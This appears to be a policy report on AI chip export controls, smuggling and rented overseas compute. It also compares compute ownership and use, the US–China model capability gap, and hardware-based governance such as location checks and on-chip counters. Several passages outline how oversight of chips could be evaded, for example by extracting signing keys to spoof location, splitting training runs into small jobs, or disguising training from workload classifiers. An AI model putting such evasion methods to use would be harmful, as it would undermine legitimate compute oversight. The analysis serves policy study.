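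Industry insiders say that Chinese companies have Blackwell chips in China. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that the companies have built several large clusters there with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these clusters fall far short of what they need for training.

### Customer checks and inspections

The November rule relies on suppliers and data centres to find out who is renting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers such checks straightforward for a single provider. But a customer can split its work among several providers, none of which sees all of it. Tan adds that shell companies can hide the real customer.

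Chinese companies are already looking for ways to rent computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Insiders say it will be hard to find clusters large enough to train new models this way. Customer checks should therefore work better against large training runs than against smaller jobs that a company can split among several providers.

The exemption for systems that recommend products or posts could be a larger gap. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance. If BIS let ByteDance describe most of its computing as video recommendation, the rule would not cover one of the largest users.

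Tan warns that the cost of these checks could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. For now that risk is small, because Huawei cannot meet demand in China and has no plans for large-scale exports.

More inspectors would help with both smuggling and renting. BIS already struggles to check the hardware it controls, and the new rule will add about a hundred licence applications a year. But inspections are labour-intensive, and someone can move the chips after the inspector leaves. The Megaspeed case suggests a shortage of inspectors was not the only problem. BIS had grounds for suspicion in September 2024 and Nvidia stopped its sales nine months later, but the Commerce Department took another 17 months to blacklist the company.

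### Chips that report their location

A chip could show roughly where it is by answering messages from a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that the answer comes from that chip. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

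greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in mainland China or Hainan. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which makes the real distance shorter still. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may simply be busy. Several servers in different places can narrow down the position.

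Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign the messages. The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's new terms for foreign AI cloud companies would probably make location reporting more common.

The main security weakness is the key, because smugglers who extracted it could send the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer in its place. Researchers have repeatedly broken into similar protected areas in other processors. Ansari regards large-scale spoofing as a theoretical concern so far, but smugglers have had little reason to attempt it. They could also disconnect a chip from the internet, in which case the server could detect that the chip had stopped responding but could not locate it.

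Location data could also reveal where a customer keeps its computers, although some designs try to limit what the server learns. The effect on sales depends on what buyers think the feature can do. Some proposals would let an authority slow or disable a chip that fails a location check, and Ansari expects many governments to refuse to give a foreign power that control. A feature that only reports a chip's location would not allow this, but foreign buyers may doubt that it will stay so limited.

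Location checks would do nothing about rentals, because a check on a chip in Johor would correctly show that it was in Johor whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

### Whether the controls fail or the chips are hard to replace

The leaks are large enough to show that the controls have not worked as intended. If IFP's shares are right, smuggling and renting have together raised China's computing power about 70% above what it would get from its own production and legal imports. This is a serious problem for supporters who argue that a small amount of leakage does not matter.

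Yet the controls still leave a lot of demand unmet. When legal sales seemed possible in January 2026, Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, with about three times the computing power that Epoch estimates smugglers had delivered before then.

Buyers also pay much more for smuggled chips than the manufacturer charges. Epoch lists one batch that sold for $103 million in China and would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer, and another that sold for $230 million instead of $180 million. These prices are evidence that Nvidia's chips are hard to replace, but they partly reflect a general shortage, since Huawei's chips have sold out too.

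The November rule should provide a better test. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule cuts off will put China's supply for frontier training a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. If Chinese companies could easily switch to domestic chips, the loss of rented ones would delay their models much less than this.

Early signs suggest some delay. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may not appear until 2027. But American companies have also been blocking Chinese attempts to distil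 their models, which may explain some of the delay. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If V5 is competitive, it will considerably weaken the case that Chinese developers need Nvidia.

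## Who has enough computing power to train and to serve frontier models

Losing rented chips hurts a Chinese developer only if its remaining chips are too few for its work. One training run can take far fewer chips than the experiments before it or serving the finished model to millions of people. A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, although two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very few.

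### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts all Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, or a little more than 1 million H100-equivalents.

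The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Adding the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by then raises China's share to about 8%. Also adding King's lower estimate for rented chips, 670,000, would bring it to about 12%.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by dividing chip sales among the buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom. It assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to those companies and all of Huawei's to China. The estimates for Oracle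 and for buyers of AMD's chips are based on weaker evidence, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used for research, training and serving in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
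| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies. Google DeepMind uses about a third of Google's computing power, while roughly half goes to Google's cloud business and some goes to other products. Meta uses many of its chips to select the posts and advertisements that its users see. Developers also rent from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

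The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices, gives almost the same answer, 1.64 million.

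The figure for Anthropic is less well supported. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its chips may be cheaper. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how the parent company divides its chips.

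The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks about 16 million were running at the time, so more than half of the world's AI computing power went to other users. The dataset does not yet cover Chinese developers.

### Training DeepSeek-V3

A common estimate is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Two of the six are used to run the token through the model, and the other four are used to work backwards through it and adjust the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used to process a given token count as active.

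DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful historical case because its developers published the details. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025):

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

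DeepSeek used H800s, the version of the H100 made for China. At its peak 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, one H800 performs 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations a day, so the run would take about 19,000 chip-days. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens:

180,000 × 14.8 ÷ 24 = 111,000 chip-days

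The chips therefore reached about 17% of their peak computing speed. At 111,000 chip-days, the run would take 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, close to the 55 days reported in *LLMs4All* (2025). Later stages of training brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

### Serving the same model

DeepSeek also published figures for 24 hours in February 2025, which the cloud company Atlas Cloud reproduces. They cover V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size. An average of 1,814 H800s read 608 billion tokens of input and produced 168 billion tokens of output, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user:

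168 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.94 million tokens per second

1.94 million ÷ 21 ≈ 93,000 users at once

93,000 ÷ 1,814 ≈ 51 users per chip

Serving a million users continuously would therefore take about 20,000 chips, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek used for training. In less than six days, they would use as many chip-days as the whole training run.

If each customer receives text for ten minutes a day and demand is spread evenly, enough capacity for a million simultaneous users can serve 144 million customers. But an AI agent that works around the clock needs as much capacity as 144 such customers.

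The number of users a chip can serve depends on the software, the length of the conversations and the speed that users expect. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from each server of eight H100s, compared with DeepSeek's average of 14,800, though the LMSYS test used fairly short prompts of 2,000 tokens.

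Memory also has a large effect on how fast a chip can serve a model. When each user gets 50 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second for each H200, while its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 for each H100. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the model's weights take up 671 GB at one byte each, which is more than the 640 GB of memory in a server of eight H100s and less than the 1,128 GB in a server of eight H200s. Epoch AI's totals are in H100-equivalents, which count only arithmetic speed, so they are a better guide to who can train models than to who can serve them.

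### What newer models need

Leading Chinese models have grown much larger since V3. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3.

The computing power behind the most notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold each year, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A run that started at V3's size and grew at that rate for two years would need 16 to 25 times as much:

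16 × 111,000 ≈ 1.8 million chip-days

25 × 111,000 ≈ 2.8 million chip-days

A developer would need 20,000 to 31,000 H800s to finish such a training run in 90 days. The largest American runs are probably bigger still, because they started out larger. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released before DeepSeek-V3, has 11 times as many active parameters as V3.

The rule of six operations also covers only pre-training, and developers now put more of their computing power into post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Reinforcement learning also uses less of the chips' arithmetic capacity than pre-training does, because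 so much of it is decoding.

### Signs of scarcity in China

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3. The company said demand was close to the limit of its capacity and that "our GPUs are feeling it", according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Many users found the model slower than its American rivals. The shortage did not affect every company equally, since Tencent extended a free trial of its own model the same week.

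American developers were also competing for chips, and the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, but they could sign contracts for several gigawatts of new capacity. Moonshot has had to give up capacity. It reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is now looking for chips to rent in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that computing power available in China could not replace what it rents abroad, and that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might be delayed until mid-2027. Meanwhile, data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity because of the new American rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

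The low prices of Chinese AI services are weak evidence that chips are plentiful, especially as Chinese chipmakers have been raising their own prices. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that attributes the low prices to a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models, and warns that the industry might not make a profit until 2030.

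A shortage of chips may also help explain why Chinese companies publish so many open-weight models. Other people run these models on their own chips, so a developer can reach users it lacks the chips to serve. Jin and colleagues note that Alibaba released more than 100 such models in 2024 and that Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) later became more open. American and Chinese researchers now use Chinese open models at similar rates. But the shortage is probably just one of several reasons for this openness. Beijing was encouraging open innovation by 2015, well before the chip controls, and Alibaba offers its recent Qwen 4 only through its own service.

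### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators express the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached the score of today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and has a separate estimate for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, used 16 benchmarks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes one for hacking and other cyber skills.

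| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months behind |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
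| Epoch AI cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months behind |
| LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 81.1 points, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 |

A gap of 3% on LiveBench and a gap of several months can both be correct, because a test shows little difference between leading models when they all score near the top. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%.

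The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, but The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that independent measurements show a steady gap, while CAISI's shows a widening one.

Kimi K3 led to the boldest claims that Chinese models had nearly caught up. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the gap had shrunk to weeks. The British and American testing bodies then tested K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in Chrome's software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports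 that K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in 20 of the tasks on average. K3 was therefore close to the frontier in some kinds of coding but well behind it in cyberattacks.

By late November, Tom's Hardware put the gap at up to nine months, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models. Four to nine months is a fair summary of the broader measures for 2026. The gap has widened and narrowed since 2023 but has not closed.

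### Why the gap is not larger

Weak tests can make a gap of months look like a gap of weeks, but they do not explain how companies with perhaps an eighth of the world's computing power stay within a year of the leaders.

More efficient methods can partly make up for limited computing power. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with a fraction of its active parameters. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. But DeepSeek still relied on foreign chips, from Nvidia, to train V3, and IFP estimates that rented and smuggled chips still provide over 40% of China's computing power.

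Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot says K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides an indirect test of copying. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so the final training run should take a larger share of its research computing. That share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI, as this theory predicts, but only 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

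The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is more informative. A person familiar with the company blamed it partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and expected the November rule to prolong it. Moonshot has reportedly switched to copying from Google's and Meta's models. If these anonymous accounts are right, both distillation and foreign chips were helping to keep the gap small. A Chinese company can therefore be very short of chips and still stay only a few months behind, because it need not repeat all of the leaders' failed experiments.

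### Whether limits bind on experiments, serving or training

Most research computing goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that a company never releases. Denain and Wu compare OpenAI's budget in 2024 with those of the two Chinese companies over 12 months in 2024 and 2025:

| | Research computing | Share for final training runs | Cost of final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
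| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

These figures measure spending, and the difference in computation performed may be smaller because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, OpenAI could spend more than 20 times as much on experiments as either company. Qian says the shortage leaves researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for the laboratories to recruit people who work in the United States.

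OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used only about 5% of the total.

The November 2026 rule shows how the answer depends on the size of the model. With the 758 H100s that it can still rent abroad without a licence, a Chinese company could train another DeepSeek-V3:

111,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 146 days

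It could also serve such a model to about 39,000 people at once. But a training run of 1.8 million chip-days would take more than six years. Chip limits therefore mainly restrict experiments and serving for models of V3's size, but they can also restrict the final training run for the newest models, at least for companies like Moonshot that depend on rented chips. Moonshot had enough chips to train K3 in 2026 but too few to serve everyone who wanted it. It expects to have trouble training K4 on time without its overseas chips.

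### Smaller companies and other countries

Few places outside the United States and China have much computing power. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers up to early 2025 and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, with Britain, Germany and Japan far behind. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it groups machines by location rather than by owner, so China's 15% is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 5%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by universities and governments fell.

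A well-funded start-up or a mid-sized government could still afford to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. If the final run costs $5.6 million and accounts for the same share of research computing as at the three companies above (10 to 23%), the whole project would need about $25–58 million of computing. A run of 1.8 to 2.8 million chip-days would cost $85–135 million at the same $2 per chip-hour, not counting experiments.

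Smaller developers can avoid most of this cost by training smaller models or adapting open ones. The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab recently released Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. A small Qwen model from Alibaba has the same score, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores more than three times as high. Kimi K3 is much stronger than Inkling 2 Mini, and anyone can download it. But its weights would fill the memory of ten H200s even at half a byte per parameter, so most small companies would have to rent the chips or pay someone else to run it.

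OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, so a company can reach the frontier without owning its chips. But they can commit to far more capacity than a small company can, and OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. In a hypothetical scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

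## Whether a concentrated supply chain gives governments a hold over AI

A government that wanted to slow or supervise AI development would have few companies to deal with. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly all the leading chips depend on TSMC and three memory makers. Some researchers see this concentration as a safeguard that governments should protect. Critics point to high prices, dependence on Taiwan and South Korea, and too much power in Washington. So far the United States has used its position to hold back China, win cooperation from allies and collect money from chip sales, but hardly at all to control how companies develop AI. When it wanted to restrict a particular model in June 2026, it sent an order to the developer instead of using its hold over the chip supply.

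### Why few suppliers could make AI easier to govern

Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses enough electricity to be noticed. A government can stop people from buying the chips and can estimate how many operations the chips perform. Ansari describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable for these reasons.

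*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with nuclear technology. Each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes an international agency to check each country's rules on AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would add a worldwide chip register and limits on chip production.

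Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could keep the option of halting AI development if they later judged it too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. The plan in the paper has five main parts:

1. States ban training runs above a set amount of computing.
2. They move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.
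3. They track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres.
4. They restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on training with less computing power.
5. They let other states verify that they are complying.

People could still run existing models. The plan targets training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so there are far fewer training sites to monitor.

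Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset". New chips come from a few factories, which are much easier to monitor than chips that companies have already sold. Barnett therefore wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept future inspections. Under this plan, small buyers would mostly rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.

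American export policy partly works against governments' hold over AI. Most of the known overseas computing power linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, where inspectors could easily find it. Smuggled chips are much harder to trace. If the November 2026 limits on renting push Chinese companies towards smuggling, the limits will make chips harder to track, even if they reduce China's total computing power.

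A small share of untracked chips could defeat the plan. In the earlier example, a training run 25 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's would occupy 31,000 chips for 90 days. That is about 5% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Those chips are scattered among many owners and would be difficult to use together, but a government trying to enforce a worldwide limit could not ignore them.

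### Market power and dependence on two countries

The same concentration lets a few companies charge high prices. The US Justice Department has asked about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether the company has pressured customers, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Officials want to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a main channel for distributing AI. The broader investigation began under President Biden and has produced no public finding. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law after buying the networking company Mellanox. The announcement came during trade talks with Washington, so the finding is hard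 to separate from the dispute over chips.

In June 2026, consumers and small businesses in California sued the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging that they had agreed to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM while moving production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). XTB's *"Rammmagedon" ends up in court* (2026) notes that Samsung and SK Hynix took part in a price-fixing cartel between 1998 and 2002, but that a similar suit in 2018 failed for lack of evidence. James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, reports that federal courts have twice declined to infer an agreement from the companies' simultaneous production cuts.

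The new suit relies on the shift to HBM as evidence of an agreement. An agreement will be difficult to prove this way, because each company had its own reason to make more HBM when AI companies were competing to buy it. IDC's observation that memory makers are putting profit ahead of volume is also consistent with three companies reaching the same decision separately. Concentration can therefore raise prices for buyers even if no company has broken the law.

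Dependence on Taiwan and South Korea is a separate problem. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off most of the world's leading-edge logic dies, including those for American companies and for the chips that governments hope to offer as a reward for cooperation. TSMC's factories in Arizona reduce this risk somewhat. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories in South Korea, so memory production will stay concentrated there.

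Governments could increase competition without giving up much control. Barnett's argument depends mainly on which countries have chip factories and whether they would accept inspections. Three more memory makers in allied countries would put downward pressure on prices and bring the total to six, and every nuclear good in Belfield's comparison has at least that many manufacturers. Competition and control conflict more in the case of China's CXMT, which could relieve the memory shortage but would also give China more HBM.

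### What Washington has obtained from allies

American pressure has worked best on allies whose companies depend on American technology and have no equally scarce product to bargain with. Japan and the Netherlands, which make chipmaking machines that the United States cannot easily replace, have kept their exemption from the December 2024 equipment rule even though their own controls are looser in places.

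Japan may also have influenced which Chinese companies the United States restricts. If AI Frontiers is right that lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron kept CXMT off the Entity List, an ally's commercial interest has protected the Chinese company with the best chance of making HBM in volume. The MATCH Act would threaten allied toolmakers with American controls in an attempt to change this.

South Korea has had less success, although its companies make most of the world's HBM. It received no exemption in December 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory factories in China that need American tools. In 2023 BIS gave both companies open-ended permission to supply those factories. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year, and then approved shipments for 2026 only. Annual approval lets Washington reconsider whether the factories may expand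 or modernise.

None of these arrangements commits an ally to supervise AI development. The American policy closest to Belfield's proposal was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which made access to large numbers of chips conditional on data centre security. The rule angered allies placed in its middle tier, and the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply.

### Payments and favours

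The administration has used American companies' licences to raise money and protect domestic supply. It first sought 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China and later imposed a 25% duty on chips such as the H200. The duty would have raised at most about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026. The licence conditions cover military use, remote users and American orders, but do not limit the size or purpose of a civilian buyer's training runs.

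When officials decide case by case, companies also benefit from being close to them. While running Nvidia, Jensen Huang built a relationship with President Trump. He joined the president's trip to China and received the National Medal of Science from him. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares. NDTV found no indication that Trump was involved in the competition investigation.

Nvidia's top lawyer also contacted Commerce Department investigators in August 2025 to ask about their inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The New York Times found no evidence that Nvidia had influenced the outcome, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. These contacts show how much a company can gain from access when officials can approve or block billions of dollars of sales one licence at a time, though they do not prove that Nvidia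 received favours.

### Rare earths and the truce with China

China has its own hold over the supply chain. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, motors and precision machines. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them. By July, the United States had lifted controls on chip-design software in exchange for renewed shipments of rare earths.

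The dispute escalated again that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. The controls would have covered some products made abroad with very small amounts of Chinese material, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American tools. China also said it would review exports for advanced chip production case by case.

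In South Korea on 30 October, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended its October measures until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended its rule on affiliates for the same period and has since extended that suspension to 10 January 2027. China kept its April licensing system in place, so it could slow shipments again.

The truce shows that Chinese pressure can change American chip policy, within limits. BIS added no companies to the Entity List for about a year afterwards, and Trump later suggested that the Commerce Department might have delayed action against Megaspeed to protect relations with China. But the November 2026 rule on rented computing took effect during the truce, and the core controls on chips, HBM and chipmaking equipment remained.

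### What a chip cannot show about its use

Governments can count chips more easily than they can find out what the chips are used for. An H200 can be used to train a language model, answer customers' questions with one, or run a climate simulation. Export rules classify chips by speed, and location checks can show roughly where a chip is, but neither shows how it is being used.

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. Four of them show the problem:

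| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, power use and network use at one provider | Work split among providers, and chips a company owns | Ready |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Training disguised as other work | Ready where the provider cooperates |
| Power monitoring | A large, steady load | Whether the load comes from AI | Ready for rough detection |
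| Counters built into the chip | How many operations it has performed | What the operations were for | Needs research |

Classification software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests. At that rate, it would misjudge 50 jobs in every thousand even if nobody tried to deceive it. No one has systematically tested it against deliberate deception. A developer could also hide a training run by dividing it into smaller jobs. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which its developers could in theory have split into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

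Secure counters on the chip would be harder to evade. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks with up to 40,000 transistors each:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

Blocks of circuitry built into a chip would each need regular permission to keep working and would disable part of the chip without it. They would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. However, no working prototype exists. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them.

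Ansari argues that such hardware does not need to be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands one by one would be impractical. The hardware would only need to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors could find, as nuclear safeguards do. Foreign governments' objections to a remote off switch may be harder to overcome. Some designs would require several governments to agree before a chip is disabled, but nobody has worked out the details.

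### How better algorithms and new factories weaken the hold

Even a perfect count of operations would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Take a training run that needs 1.8 million chip-days now. After two years, the same result would need:

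1.8 million ÷ 3² = 200,000 chip-days

1.8 million ÷ 60² = 500 chip-days

A Chinese company can rent up to 758 H100s abroad without a licence. With that many, the first would take about nine months and the second less than a day. The higher estimate is extreme, but even the lower one would force governments to keep lowering their limits and monitoring smaller groups of chips.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a limit on dangerous AI than for export controls. Export controls aim to preserve a lead, and American companies can use better algorithms too. But a model capable enough to help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if others have better ones.

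Developers are also learning to train across distant sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to match them. If it can, governments could no longer count on finding a frontier training run in one large building.

New factories matter most if they are in countries that reject inspections. TSMC's expansion in Arizona spreads production to another place but keeps it within the same company, unlike the growth of China's own industry. Huawei's 2026 output is small compared with Nvidia's, but it equals about 880,000 H100s, or 28 times the number in the 90-day training run. A worldwide limit would therefore need China's agreement, even though China makes a small share of the world's AI chips.

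The most useful monitoring hardware may arrive after governments' hold over the supply chain has weakened. Ansari reports an estimate that secure on-chip counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the counters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. ASML's lead in lithography could last longer than that, but SMIC already makes AI chips without ASML's best machines, so governments' hold could weaken long before China catches up in lithography.

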